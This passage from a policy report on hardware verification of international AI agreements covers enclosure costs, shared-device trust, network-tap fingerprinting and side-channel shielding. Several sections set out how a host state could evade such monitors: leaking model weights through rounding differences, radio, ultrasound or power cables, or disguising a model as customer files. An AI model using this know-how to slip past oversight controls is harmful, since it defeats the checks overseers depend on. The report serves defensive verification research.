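| Encryption | $0 | $0 | $3,000 | Petrie and Aarne's estimate of computing power |
| Assembly and trial running | $25 | $170 | $1,100 | Assumed hours |
| Spares during repairs | $100 | $460 | $2,100 | Llama 3 fault rate; assumed share and length of repairs |
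| False alarms, reversible | $2 | $20 | $200 | Assumed alarm rates |
| Inspectors | $120 | $270 | $600 | Assumed staffing |
| Interrupted training | $10 | $80 | $700 | Assumed number of stops |
| Total | About $380 | About $1,500 | About $10,100 | |

The middle total is 1.5 per cent of the cost of the accelerator, or about $150 million for the cluster. The share would be about 2 per cent for an accelerator that costs $60,000 and 1 per cent for one that costs $190,000. It falls more slowly than the price rises because each idle day costs more when the accelerator is more expensive.

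More than half of the middle total comes from repairs, inspectors and lost time. The sensors and mesh, which have received most of the research, make up about a sixth. Engineers who want to make enclosures cheaper should therefore start by speeding up repairs. Returning a tray in one week instead of four would save up to $1,600 per accelerator, which is more than the price of the most expensive mesh in the table.

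The total leaves out the guarantee processor and any slowdown it causes. Ansari points out that no published work has yet addressed how much speed a chip would lose if all its data passed through such a processor. Each 1 per cent of lost speed would add $1,000, so a 2 per cent slowdown would more than double the middle estimate. The processor's price probably matters less, because Petrie and colleagues allow one processor to serve several accelerators in the same enclosure.

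### Why the price of a bank's module is a poor guide

HSMs generally sell for several thousand to a few tens of thousands of dollars. A $10,000 HSM card has about 0.04 square metres of surface. At the same price per square metre, an enclosure for a tray of four accelerators would cost $200,000, or $50,000 per accelerator, which would be too expensive even with strong political support.

But the buyer of an HSM also pays for a cryptographic processor, its software, years of support and the maker's profit. The maker also has to recover the cost of design and certification from a small number of sales. Higher volume would lower that cost per unit. Petrie and Aarne budget $10 million to $100 million for developing a whole flexHEG, which is $100 to $1,000 per accelerator if spread over one cluster of 100,000. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) cites an Epoch AI count of 20.2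 million frontier AI chips worldwide. Spread over that many, the same budget would come to about 50 cents to $5 each.

Payment terminals are made in volumes closer to those AI enclosures would need. They sell for a few hundred dollars even with a mesh inside, although they need far less protection. The HSM price is mainly a warning that the first few hundred AI enclosures could easily cost ten times as much as later ones.

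### Board, tray or rack?

The size of the enclosure has little effect on the cost of materials. An enclosure around a rack has much larger walls than one around a board, but it holds 72 accelerators, so the wall area per accelerator is similar. Size matters much more for encryption and for what happens if nobody can open the enclosure.

The table uses the same method for boards and racks as for trays. It assumes each board needs as much plumbing and labour as a tray. For a rack, it assumes $1,500 to $36,000 of plumbing, 20 to 100 hours of labour, and repairs on the spot that stop the whole rack for four hours to a day. The last two rows assume that one hardware fault in ten permanently disables an accelerator.

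| | Board | Tray | Rack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accelerators inside | 2 | 4 | 72 |
| Wall per accelerator | 0.15 m² | 0.2 m² | 0.125 m² |
| Middle estimate per accelerator, with encryption built in | About $1,500 | About $1,500 | About $1,200 |
| Extra cost if the accelerators must do the encryption | $3,000 | $3,000 | $500 |
| Capacity lost over four years if nobody opens the enclosure, and others inside keep working after a fault | 2.7% | 2.7% | 2.7% |
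| The same, if one fault stops everything inside | 5% | 10% | 75% |

Enclosing a whole rack is clearly the cheapest choice for accelerators without encryption circuits, because only the slower traffic to other racks then needs protection. For the newest racks, the middle cost estimates for different enclosure sizes differ by much less than their uncertainty, so the size should be chosen for security and ease of repair.

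Sealing an enclosure for life costs more than it seems to save. Even if the remaining accelerators keep working after every fault, the lost capacity is worth $2,700 per accelerator, which is above the ordinary limit even without the cost of a mesh. Supervised repairs are cheaper unless they are very slow.

### Fitting enclosures to existing machines

The manufacturer of a new machine can design the case, pipes and mesh together and seal the tray after its normal factory tests. Protection on the chip could also be cheap to produce. Ansari calculates that 10,000 small security blocks would take up less than 1 per cent of an H100's area, though adding them means redesigning the chip.

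A retrofit costs more relative to the value of the chip it protects. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) gives the price of 16 H100s in mid-2025 as about $500,000, or $31,000 each. Lost time costs less for these chips, so the middle estimate falls to about $1,100. Two weeks in a workshop to fit the enclosure would add $300 of lost use, and encrypting the links without dedicated circuits would add about $900. The total of $2,300 is 7 to 8 per cent of the price of the chip, though a smaller share of the full data-centre cost. If the chip is already halfway through its useful life, the owner also has only half as long to benefit from the work.

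Seals, locks and cameras would be a much cheaper retrofit than meshed enclosures, but would give much weaker protection. An hour of labour and $20 of seals per tray comes to $30 per accelerator, and many data centres already have the cameras. With the same inspectors as before, the total would be $150 to $630 per accelerator, plus the cost of supervised repairs. For all 20.2 million frontier chips, that would be about $3 billion to $13 billion. Meshed enclosures would cost more than $20 billion at the H100 estimate, even before the extra costs of retrofitting.

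*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* gives one to two years as an optimistic estimate for a retrofit if the chips are already being tracked. The alternative is to replace insecure chips, which *Verifying International Agreements on AI* says may be necessary if verification relies on features inside the chip. Replacing an H100 at its 2025 price would cost more than ten times as much as enclosing it. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* describes retrofits as especially valuable because the stock of unprotected chips keeps growing while designers work on better ones.

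### Who would pay?

AI developers might buy part of the protection anyway to keep their model weights from being stolen. The *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (2026), written for developers who want to protect their models against the most capable attackers, calls for comprehensive tamper protection on accelerators that handle model weights. A developer that followed it would already be paying for sensors and a mesh. Petrie and Aarne also expect companies to develop tamper resistance commercially for this purpose. An agreement would then mainly add the cost of inspectors, supervised repairs and a way for the verifier to control the keys, which together make up a little over half of the middle estimate. The saving would disappear if the verifier refused to trust an enclosure the host had bought.

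Chip makers would have a reason to contribute if enclosures opened new markets. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* argues that governments might need fewer export controls if they could check what chips were doing, and that companies could then sell to more customers. It adds that governments would need to be extremely confident in the checks before lifting existing controls.

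Private companies could also pay for much of the checking under export controls. Avellar and Grunewald propose that exporters or accredited auditors do it, because the Bureau of Industry and Security, the American agency in charge, has too few resources. The $450 million requested for the whole agency for 2027 would not fully cover the shortfall. It is also less than the extra $500 million that the owner of one large cluster would pay if costs rose by 5 per cent.

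Under an agreement between states, the host country could pay for the hardware, but it should not choose or employ the inspectors. Paying them from a common budget to which every party contributes, as the IAEA does, would avoid that conflict of interest. Baker estimates that inspecting AI chips would cost very roughly as much as the nuclear inspections states already accept, or less, counting the economic activity that inspections disrupt. He assumes that the rules cover only very large-scale AI development in data centres and that developers could not get around them by using ordinary consumer chips.

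A company could absorb a cost increase of 1 or 2 per cent. At 5 per cent, a company that paid for enclosures while its rivals did not would be at a disadvantage, so the requirement would have to apply to all of them at once.

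## Can rival states trust the same enclosure, or do without one?

Even an enclosure that nobody could open unnoticed would be useless to an agreement if one side suspected the other of building something into it. The host would fear that the device could copy its secrets or shut down its accelerators, while the verifier would fear a weakness known only to the host. Inspecting the seal would not settle either fear, because the fault would have been there before anyone closed the enclosure. Some researchers therefore want to avoid shared security chips by leaving the accelerators unsealed, guarding the building and recording everything that passes through its cables.

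### Why a shared device is hard to trust

A state that makes the device can rig it in its own favour. If the verifier supplies it, the host must allow a rival's electronics into the data halls where its models run. If the host supplies it, its engineers may have copied the signing key before delivery. A neutral maker would help, but there are few to choose from. NIST's *Analyzing Collusion Threats in the Semiconductor Supply Chain* (2025) notes that most chip designers have no factories and rely on offshore ones, especially for the most advanced chips. A designer, a factory and a packaging company may all handle a chip before the two states see it, and any of them could alter it.

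*Verifying International Agreements on AI* proposes that all parties use the same device, keep it as simple as possible and publish the design after vetting it together. A state that hid a weakness in the device would expose its own data centres too, unless exploiting the weakness required a secret that only that state had. Simplicity matters because somebody has to check the whole design. The Linux operating system has millions of lines of code, and researchers have found more than 1,000 vulnerabilities in it in recent years. Some programs that keep virtual machines apart have only tens of thousands of lines. The parties would also need to revoke the key that authorises new firmware, which the chip's designer normally holds, and agree on who holds the next one.

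A factory may not follow the published design, so the other side can pick units at random and take them apart to check. Technicians strip the chip layer by layer, scan each layer with an electron microscope, reconstruct the circuit and compare it with the design. A modern chip can have up to 100 layers. To save time, a laboratory can use a separate copy of the chip for each layer, so a complete scan may require 100 chips. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* lists comparing the scans with the design as an open research problem.

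Teardown destroys the device it checks, so no device in service has been examined this way. Some alterations may also be missed under a microscope. Cankaya cites an attack that changes only the dopants, the trace impurities that make silicon conduct. It adds no circuits and leaves the layout unchanged, and Cankaya calls it nearly impossible to detect even with electron microscopy. This assessment appears in *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, a working draft for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American organisation concerned with the dangers of advanced AI. *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, however, cites work suggesting that targeted scans can find even analogue alterations.

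*Destructive Hardware Trojan Detection Protocol Brainstorming*, a post on the forum of the blockchain research group Flashbots, points out that a verifier could invent a finding because nobody else can repeat a destructive test. Stopping the test halfway would preserve some evidence, but the verifier would then have to prove which chip the remains came from. Two rival states could reduce this problem by doing the test together in one laboratory, but they would show each other how well they can analyse chips.

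Buying parts from several makers avoids dependence on any one of them. Two devices from different suppliers can then perform the same calculation, and a disagreement shows that one has given a false result. This works only if the suppliers have not coordinated their backdoors, and two brands from the same factory are not really independent. The comparison also cannot detect a device that gives correct answers while leaking secrets by another route.

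In *Verifiable Semiconductor Manufacturing*, Ilhan, Withers and colleagues (2026) reviewed attacks and countermeasures from design through manufacture and found that no single technique protects well enough. The attacks include malicious circuit blocks bought from outside companies, altered dopants and a different piece of silicon swapped into the package. Software updates cannot repair any of these once the chip is in service. Ilhan and colleagues recommend several layers of defence, with the strictest checks on the chips whose corruption would do the most harm. In an enclosure, these would be the guarantee processor and the circuit that raises the alarm. They also want neutral bodies to do the checks, and ways for factories to share data without revealing trade secrets.

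Inspectors can supplement microscope examination of chips by monitoring the factories that make them. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* rates factory inspection, with cameras and interviews, as feasible within a year. It is also hard to limit knowledge of a secret change to a few people. An experienced hardware manufacturer interviewed for *Verifying International Agreements on AI* explained that changing an existing chip's masks, the stencils used to make it, normally requires several approvals and leaves a paper trail that many employees can see. This makes it harder for a rogue engineer to alter a chip secretly, but a government that controls the company could presumably choose who sees the paperwork.

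### How nuclear inspectors and hosts shared equipment

Arms-control researchers have faced a similar problem with warheads. An inspector wants to confirm that a warhead is real, but the radiation measurements needed for this also reveal design secrets. Cankaya describes two systems that put a barrier between the measurements and the inspector. CIVET analyses the readings with jointly developed software on simple hardware that both sides can inspect, and releases only a pass or a fail. TRIS uses custom hardware to perform one fixed comparison on a compressed radiation spectrum.

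These systems are encouraging because they release so little information, but AI hardware would be hard to make as simple. According to Cankaya, three decades of work on mutually trusted electronics for nuclear treaties failed at anything more complex than extremely minimal custom chips. A guarantee processor would be simple compared with an accelerator, but still far more complex than a circuit for comparing two spectra.

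States hosting nuclear inspections have also relied on controlling what information leaves the site. Their representatives accompany inspectors at all times and can read the signed but unencrypted messages from some remote seals. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* proposes similar controls for monitoring devices, limiting how much data they can send and keeping them off the internet. Without a connection, a device cannot easily pass secrets to the verifier, and the verifier cannot easily order thousands of devices to fail at once. These limits protect the host even if it never finds out what is inside the chip, but the verifier still has to know that the readings are true.

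### Recording everything at the boundary

Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026), in *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, build a whole verification scheme on this control of information. They place a gateway on every cable between a data centre and the outside world, just behind the point where encryption from outside ends. The gateway is a network tap with added functions. It works as follows:

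1. **Cleaning.** The gateway overwrites the parts of each data packet's header that could carry a hidden message, and releases packets on a fixed schedule so that their timing cannot carry one either. Some header fields need random numbers. Each side's device commits to a number before seeing the other's, then both reveal them and the gateway combines the two, so neither side can choose the result.
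2. **Hashing.** A processor computes a hash of each group of packets. A hash is a short fingerprint that changes if the data changes and from which nobody can work backwards to the data.
3. **Splitting.** The hashes travel to the verifier as light in a glass fibre. A passive optical splitter, which in its simplest form is two strands of glass fused together, gives the host an identical copy. The host recomputes the hashes and can see that nothing else went out.
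4. **Storing.** The verifier keeps the hashes. The host keeps the data.
5. **Challenging.** At any later time the verifier picks some hashes at random, and the host has to send the matching data to a closed facility. The facility hashes it again, so the host cannot substitute anything else.
6. **Replaying.** The facility repeats the declared work with the declared model and checks that the output is the same.

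If the samples match and the declared work accounts for the cluster's full capacity, the cluster has little room for secret work. Cankaya and colleagues specify the gateway in detail but only sketch the replay. Nobody had built the device when they published the design in April 2026. They expect a small team of engineers to need a few months to build a demonstration model.

The scheme is cheap because little data crosses the boundary. In the paper's example, 100,000 Hopper accelerators produce 200 million tokens (pieces of words) a second. With formatting, each token takes up about 200 bytes, so the total is 40 gigabytes per second, about a ninetieth of what a single Rubin accelerator can exchange with its neighbours. Storing a year of this traffic would take 1,260 petabytes. The hard drives would cost about 22.5 million euros, less than 1 per cent of the cost of the data centre.

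Hashing packets in large groups helps keep the host's output secret from the verifier. If every hash covered a single token, the verifier could hash all 200,000 or so tokens in a model's vocabulary, look up the matches and read the output. With 100 packets to a hash, there are far too many combinations to try. Larger groups also need less storage, but the facility must then repeat more work for each challenge.

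### Who checks the replay?

The facility has to handle the host's models and its customers' data, so it raises the same problem of trust on a smaller scale. Cankaya would put it inside the host's data centre, with at least three small computer clusters, including one trusted by the host, one by the verifier and one by a third party. All the clusters receive the same data, and nothing leaves the facility until their results match.

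Replay needs fast accelerators, which neither state can fully trust. Cankaya proposes that a small, simple computer give the accelerator only the inputs, then compare the accelerator's output with the one the host claimed. The accelerator cannot fake a match because it never receives the claimed output.

A malicious computer could still leak one bit each time it pretended to disagree, so the parties would have to agree on a maximum number of faults, as well as a procedure for interpreting failures. A host that cannot produce the data behind a hash has plainly failed the test, but if a replay gives a different output, the host may have lied about the work or there may have been a technical problem. Cankaya leaves the parties to negotiate how to investigate, and warns that treating every software error as a violation would quickly destroy the agreement.

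Replay is also difficult because accelerators round numbers, and the rounding depends on the order in which they add them, so the same request can produce slightly different outputs. A checker that tolerates small differences lets the host hide information in them, about 0.1 bits per token by Cankaya and colleagues' estimate. In a cluster of 200,000 accelerators running at full capacity, that adds up to 40 megabits per second, enough to smuggle out a one-terabyte model in less than three days. Faked hardware failures could carry only about a kilobit a day.

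Exact replay would remove most of this leak. Cankaya argues that it is possible without slowing the host's work, provided the host records its software versions, how it divided the work among accelerators, and how many requests it processed together. Cankaya has demonstrated the method on Qwen3 4B, which is much smaller than the models an agreement would cover.

### What the gateway cannot see

The gateway detects undeclared results leaving the building, but it does not observe the computation. A host could train a secret model and, instead of sending it out by cable, have someone carry it out on a drive, or use it inside the building and send out only short answers. Cankaya and colleagues acknowledge this and would also check how fully the declared work occupies the hardware and tap the links inside the cluster.

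Those inner taps are much harder to build. According to *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, a tap on a connection carrying 100 gigabytes per second would fill a one-terabyte drive in ten seconds, and a tap between individual accelerators would fill it in about one second. The taps would therefore have to record only random samples. Monitoring every link between accelerators would also require manufacturers to redesign proprietary hardware.

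The newest racks encrypt these links, which adds to the difficulty because a tap is useful only if somebody can decrypt what it records. A host would have to give the closed facility the keys or switch the encryption off, which might make its models easier to steal.

The gateway works best for serving a model to customers, because a pod can do this with little outside communication. Training may spread over the whole cluster, in which case the verifier has to either draw the boundary around all of it, which leaves more activity inside unobserved, or tap the fast links between pods.

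### Keeping signals away from other routes

The scheme works only if the monitored cables are the only way for data to leave. Cankaya assumes that guards, cameras and sensors continuously monitor everyone who enters, every device they touch, the cabling of the taps and the outside of the building. Inspectors would also check random samples of the optical parts and any seals. Cankaya requires all this because full protection against tampering by a highly capable adversary is unlikely to arrive soon, "if ever".

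Hidden hardware could communicate by radio or ultrasound, which guards cannot see or hear. MIRI's *Suppressing Side Channels in an Untrusted Data Center via Retrofitted Defenses* (2026) surveys ways such hardware could bypass the monitored cables and proposes defences that could be added to existing data centres. The study was produced in a three-week research sprint, and its transmission rates come mostly from separate laboratory experiments.

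| Hidden route | Possible rate | Proposed defence |
|---|---|---|
| Radio from ordinary memory chips | 300 kilobits per second nearby; 100 through 15 cm of concrete | Sheet metal, jammers and antennas |
| Ultrasound in air | 800 kilobits per second at 0.7 m | Metal between racks; sensors; searches for transmitters |
| Ultrasound in metal | 17 megabits per second through 6 cm of steel | Air gaps and vibration-damping mounts |
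| Power cables | Several megabits per second | Filters, added noise and sensors |
| Electrical signals in coolant | Hundreds of kilobits per second (estimate) | Earthed pipes; a tank where the water falls through air |

MIRI does not try to block every signal. A noisy channel can carry at most

C = B × log₂(1 + S/N)

bits per second, where B is the range of frequencies in use, S the strength of the signal and N that of the noise. The verifier can reduce S with metal and filters and raise N with a jammer. To hold a band one gigahertz wide to one kilobit per second, the signal has to be about 1.4 million times weaker than the noise. Some existing shielded enclosures weaken radio signals ten billion times, but AI racks need openings for air, water, power and fibre.

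The proposed design puts a thin sheet-metal enclosure around a pod of eight Blackwell racks. Pipes and cables enter through channels with at least two right-angle bends, and jammers inside fill the relevant frequencies with noise. The verifier's sensor can still detect a signal the host hides in the noise, either by subtracting the noise, whose exact pattern is known, or by listening when the jammers pause at unpredictable moments. Tempered glass under each rack would shatter if somebody drilled up from a tunnel.

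Power cables show why the design needs several defences. Commercial filters block high frequencies but still let through a range of several kilohertz. With a signal a hundred times stronger than the noise, a 10-kilohertz range carries about 67 kilobits per second per cable, or 4.3 megabits per second over a pod's 64 cables. MIRI expects that jamming and sensors together could reduce this to tens of bits per second per cable. At 30 bits per second per cable, the pod could leak about 2 kilobits per second.

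### Is a few kilobits per second low enough?

MIRI aims for a limit of less than 10 kilobits per second. In its example, a model with 70 billion parameters, stored at one byte each, takes up 560 billion bits and would take about three and a half years to move in or out at 5 kilobits per second. Ordinary training across several pods would also be impossible over such a slow link.

The example is less reassuring for a large site, because the limit applies to each pod and 100,000 accelerators would fill about 174 pods. If each pod already held a different part of the model and leaked it at 5 kilobits per second, the whole model would leak in about a week. A host that wanted only the model's answers would need to leak much less data. Five kilobits per second is roughly a hundred words of plain text per second, enough for a stolen design or a military plan. The limit therefore makes it hard to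 move a secret model but does little to stop a host from using one already inside.

Regular memory wipes would help with this. The verifier fills all the memory and storage with random data and checks that it is there, which leaves no space for a secret model. Cankaya estimates that this would take tens of minutes for a pod's working memory and hours for its drives. The host would then have to bring the secret model in again. A hidden channel would be slow, but the host could disguise the model as customers' documents or images, because Cankaya and colleagues' gateway does not restrict the content of incoming data. The gateway would have hashed those files, so a later challenge might still expose them.

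MIRI estimates that the shielding parts would cost $35,000 to $150,000 per pod, or 0.1 to 0.5 per cent of the price of the pod's eight racks. That is $60 to $260 per accelerator, compared with about $490 for the sensors, mesh and altered cooling in the middle estimate for sealed trays. Guards and inspections are extra. The design relies on occasionally taking whole racks apart to look for hidden hardware, and ten racks cost about $40 million. Inspecting ten racks this way could therefore cost more than shielding a site with 100,000 accelerators, which would cost $6 million to $26 million.

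The study acknowledges that its weakest point is whether a destructive search would find a device that a state had hidden during manufacture. It offers only an intuition that the risk of discovery would deter a host. It also recommends that the parties build a prototype and attack it before relying on the design.

This approach still needs an enclosure, but a much simpler one. The metal box has doors for maintenance and only needs to keep signals in. It doesn't have to detect a needle or erase a key, so repairs are simpler and the owner can use existing accelerators. However, the verifier has to rely on guards to notice when a technician leaves something behind.

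### Using several methods at once

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* would not rely on either approach alone. It describes six layers of verification, each of which could in principle check compliance on its own:

- **Security features in the chips** record what the chips do and sign the records.
- **Network taps** compare the data passing between machines with the declared work.
- **Analogue sensors**, such as power meters, show whether the chips are doing more than the host declared. Trusted computers also repeat samples of the declared work.
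- **Whistleblower programmes** give employees a safe way to report violations.
- **Interviews** may reveal inconsistencies among people who are covering something up.
- **National intelligence agencies** look for violations without needing the host's help.

This scheme still needs physical protection. The chip layer depends on secure boot, which must at least reveal tampering, whether through software or by someone opening the machine. Unless the chips can prevent tampering, inspectors have to check random samples of them. The taps and sensors also need tamper-evident casings, though these are much easier to make for a small monitoring device than for a hot accelerator.

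The layers based on people also strengthen the technical ones, because defeating a chip or a tap takes specialists, and any of them could reveal the violation. AI development can also involve many people. OpenAI listed 287 contributors to GPT-4, and Google listed 1,254 to Gemini. A state could still limit a violation to a small, closely watched group, and the number of people involved may fall as AI does more of the work.

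Six layers of detection may fail together. Two layers that each miss half of all violations will together miss a quarter if their failures are unrelated, but still half if they always fail together, for example because the same guards took a bribe. Chip seals, taps and power meters would all be in the same building, so whistleblowers and foreign intelligence are the layers least likely to fail with them.

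Cankaya disagrees with part of this programme and recommends that researchers put much less effort into processors that two rival states could both trust, but *Verifying International Agreements on AI* includes openly designed and heavily tested security hardware among its research priorities. Much of the disagreement is about timing, because Cankaya wants a system that can be installed within weeks or months, which rules out new chips. States could start with guards and taps and add better chips as they replace old ones.

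| | Sealed accelerators with guarantee processors | Guarded building with taps | Six layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| What it detects | Entry into the hardware; declared work that breaks the rules | Undeclared results leaving the site; false accounts of declared work | Both, and possibly hidden data centres |
| Whom the parties must trust | The makers of a shared device, and the inspectors who examine it | Guards and inspectors; each side's own computers | No single group, but some people in every layer |
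| Speed of deployment | One to three years for tamper-evident trays; about four to eight for new chips | Months, if the design works | Interviews and whistleblower programmes first; new chips last |
| If the host expels inspectors | Seals keep recording, but nobody reads them; accelerators still run unless the enclosure destroys them | Hashes may stop at once; accelerators run freely | Intelligence work continues; chips with expiring permits may slow down |

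### If the host expels the inspectors

A host that expels the inspectors warns the verifier by doing so. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* notes that in nuclear non-proliferation practice, a state's refusal to cooperate can create a presumption of violation, and an AI agreement could adopt the same rule. With taps, the warning could come within seconds, because the verifier would see the hashes stop.

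But taps cannot restrain a host that has stopped cooperating. The accelerators are ordinary machines, so technicians could connect them to new cables the same day. The verifier would still have all the earlier hashes but could no longer check even past work, because only the host has the data needed to interpret the hashes.

Sealed accelerators are more useful if the inspectors eventually return. If the enclosures are still intact, the records inside could cover the whole time the inspectors were away. If a building relied on guards instead and had been without them for a month, the host could have added hidden transmitters or altered any of the servers, and the verifier would have to inspect the site again almost from the beginning.

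*Verifying International Agreements on AI* also describes chips that slow themselves down unless the verifier periodically confirms that they are in compliance. After an expulsion the confirmations would stop, and a hidden data centre would lose its usefulness in the same way. The mechanism, like any limit on a host that has left the agreement, would need protection that prevents tampering. It would also let the verifier shut down the host's computers, which is what the host feared from a shared device. Requiring several parties to approve any refusal would make abuse less likely, but a state would still have to accept that a group of foreign governments could slow its AI industry by withholding permission.

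## How close is a tested design?

Nobody seems to have published a test of a working AI tray inside a tamper-evident enclosure. Researchers have tested meshes on a bench and radio sensing in a server, accredited laboratories have tested small sealed computers, and at least one company is developing an enclosure for AI chips. The missing step is a trial that combines these parts around a hot, expensive machine and has skilled people try to break in. The main published plan for a flexHEG puts this work first because the rest of the system depends on it.

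### The first of four projects

Petrie and Aarne outline a programme that an organisation other than a chip maker could run for $10 million to $100 million. It has four projects:

| Project | Estimated work | Depends on |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Tamper-evident enclosure | 2–10 person-years | Existing technology |
| 2. Guarantee processor | 12–44 person-years | Project 1 |
| 3. Reliable record of what the accelerators computed and exchanged | About 24 person-years | Project 2 |
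| 4. Automatic checks of that record against agreed rules | 4 person-years for simple rules, 10 or more for complex ones | Projects 2 and 3 |

The total is roughly 40 to 90 person-years, of which the enclosure takes 10 at most. Teams could work on all four projects at once, since programmers can develop the checks on ordinary hardware. But a verifier could not rely on any of the results until the enclosure worked, because without it a host could rewire the connection between the accelerator and the guarantee processor, even if that processor were flawless.

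The enclosure project is small because its aim is modest. The team would study how data centres guard and maintain their machines, then choose among existing seals, locks and cameras. It would test the best options in realistic conditions, including repairs. It would then produce specific recommendations and evidence that the design is secure without disrupting the data centre too much. Developing an enclosure that could withstand an openly hostile state would be a separate project, possibly for governments with classified knowledge of hardware security. Petrie and Aarne do not estimate how long that would take or what it would cost.

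They would "ideally" have an outside red team, a group of specialists hired to attack the design. This should be a requirement for a design based on seals, because the Los Alamos team defeated every seal it tested. Without a trial attack, there would be little evidence that the design is secure beyond the designers' opinion.

Petrie and Aarne wanted flexHEGs to be ready for large-scale deployment by 2027, because companies were planning enormous data centres for 2025 to 2030 and might still be developing AI on that hardware years later. In April 2025, the enclosure project was expected to give usable results in one to three years. On that estimate, a team that started at the end of 2026 would finish between the end of 2027 and the end of 2029, and manufacturers would then have to produce the enclosures. Seals and cameras could still be in place by the end of 2027, but a new enclosure with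 sensors in its walls almost certainly could not be in wide use by then.

The complete flexHEG would take two to four years if it fitted easily into existing machines. Otherwise, it would have to wait until accelerator designers built it into new products. Petrie and Aarne call how easily it would fit the main uncertainty, and suggest reducing it by finding out how often accelerators really need maintenance.

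### Why the estimates differ

Published estimates of readiness range from "high" feasibility to "requires R&D", mostly because they rate different things.

| What is rated | Petrie and Aarne (April 2025) | *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (November 2024) | Ansari (April 2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tamper evidence | 1–3 years | High feasibility, 1–5 years | No separate rating |
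| Tampering destroys the chip's capabilities | No estimate | Medium feasibility, 1–5 years | Requires R&D, as part of hardware off-switches |
| Complete flexHEG | 2–4 years if it is easy to integrate | Medium feasibility, 2–5 years | Requires R&D |

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* uses "high" to mean that there are no major technological obstacles, only details to work out. "Medium" means that the mechanism needs some innovation, which fewer than 200 experts could probably achieve in a year. Petrie and Aarne's figure of 40 to 90 person-years for a flexHEG is well under that limit of 200 person-years.

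The high rating covers cameras and seals as well as special packaging for chips, so it does not mean that a tray with a mesh in every wall is nearly ready. The time estimates include putting the measure into practice and assume political will comparable to the American response to the attacks of 11 September 2001. Scher and Thiergart, who wrote the report, call their assumptions very optimistic and have low confidence in most of the ratings. They also list tamper-proof enclosures and the secure processor among the likely difficulties in building a flexHEG.

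Ansari uses a scale adapted from technology readiness levels, which run from 1 for a concept to 9 for a system in full use. Ansari puts verifiable claims from a flexHEG at level 2 or 3, meaning they are technically plausible but lack a working prototype, and rates physical inspection as deployable now. The flexHEG rating covers the whole chain, from the enclosure to the signed statement about a training run, with no separate rating for the enclosure. Where sources disagreed, Ansari used the more cautious assessment.

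The three assessments are therefore compatible. Cameras and seals are available, but a complete flexHEG still needs research. None of the three gives a date for an intermediate design, a tray with live sensors in its walls that reports tampering but leaves the accelerators intact. The closest is a warning Ansari quotes from the 2024 interim report on flexHEGs, that reaching a high standard of physical security "could take several years".

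Ansari adds that states can fairly easily require special hardware while only a few factories make advanced chips, but that this concentration may not last. Metering built into the chip would take 18 months to 4 years to develop and another 4 years to become widespread, by which time the opportunity may have passed. An enclosure that fits existing trays would avoid most of the wait for adoption.

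### What developers have shown

TamperSec has said more directly than any other company that it is building such an enclosure. In a hiring notice on the forum LessWrong, jonathan h writes that its product prevents modifications to AI chips on the scale of nanometres. It is meant to stop attackers from stealing data or model weights and from disabling governance mechanisms on the chip. The company was looking for engineers to design and prototype sensor layers, so the design was apparently still changing. The notice contains no measurements, and there seems to be no published test of the enclosure. Scher and Thiergart list TamperSec as earlier work in their entries on tamper-evident and tamper-proof chips, but this shows only that they knew of the company.

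*AI Chip Enclosures*, an undated plan for a start-up, proposes wrapping AI chips in a layer that works as a physical unclonable function (PUF). The goal is a layer that an attacker could not penetrate, remove or reproduce without detection, but this has not been demonstrated. In Immler and colleagues' PUF cover, a well-repaired hole did too little damage to reliably keep the key from an attacker.

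The comparison with seismometers is also imperfect because an attacker who learns how an enclosure was tested can look for a method that the testers did not try. Scientists could calibrate seismometers with explosions of known size, and the physics of an explosion does not change when a state wants to hide it.

At the AI Security Forum and elsewhere, other developers have demonstrated prototypes of hardware that checks policies locally. Petrie and Aarne also mention a flexHEG prototype that monitors an accelerator's power use in fine detail. Such demonstrations can show that a processor can observe a workload and react to it. They provide little evidence of how well the enclosure resists tampering unless somebody attacks it, and there seem to be no published results of such attacks.

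The strongest public evidence concerns separate parts of a design. *High Fidelity Security Mesh Monitoring using Low-Cost, Embedded Time Domain Reflectometry* reports attacks on a mesh with data that others can check, but the developers ran those tests themselves. An accredited laboratory has tested Private Machines' sealed server. The server is sold commercially, and HashiCorp offers an integration with its own secrets-management software. But the server contains no accelerators, and the laboratory did not test whether someone could open and reclose it unnoticed.

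A developer may be keeping better results private, but two rival states could not base an agreement on tests that neither has seen.

### Protection against thieves

AI companies may buy sealed accelerators anyway, to keep rival states from stealing their models. The SL5 Task Force, a non-profit group that works with security engineers from leading AI companies, wants the companies to be able to meet its *SL5 Standard for AI Security* by 2028 or 2029. The preliminary draft, dated March 2026, is meant to defend against an operation comparable to 1,000 experts working for years with up to $1 billion.

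The draft calls for tamper protection wherever an accelerator holds sensitive data unencrypted, including the computing cores and the part that stores the keys. Buyers are to write this into purchase contracts and approach chip makers early, because makers have to include security features before they finalise a design. Makers are also to guard against tampering during design and manufacture.

This could create a market for enclosures, but it would not show which ones work. The draft lets each company choose its mechanisms and sets no minimum for what they must detect. Buyers are to check a sample of accelerators before accepting them, but the listed checks cover memory isolation, attestation and unsigned firmware, and none involves trying to get past the tamper protection. The task force also considers it an open question whether suitable accelerators will be available in time.

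Companies buy tamper-resistant enclosures to protect their own secrets from others, but a verifier needs evidence the owner cannot falsify.

| | Against thieves | Against the owner |
|---|---|---|
| Attacker's access | Usually brief, and hidden from the owner's guards | Months, with control of the building and its power |
| Who must receive the alarm | The owner | The verifier |
| Who may reset it | The owner's security staff | The host, only with the verifier's consent |
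| Minimum aim | No theft of secrets from any machine | No undetected tampering with a large number of machines |
| Who must trust the design | The owner | Both sides |

The sensors, the mesh and the experience of running them in hot machines would serve both purposes. Control of the keys and alarms would have to change, as would some of the rules for the building. Under the SL5 draft, a company's own security officer certifies that its facility meets the requirements. In an agreement between states, this would amount to the host certifying itself.

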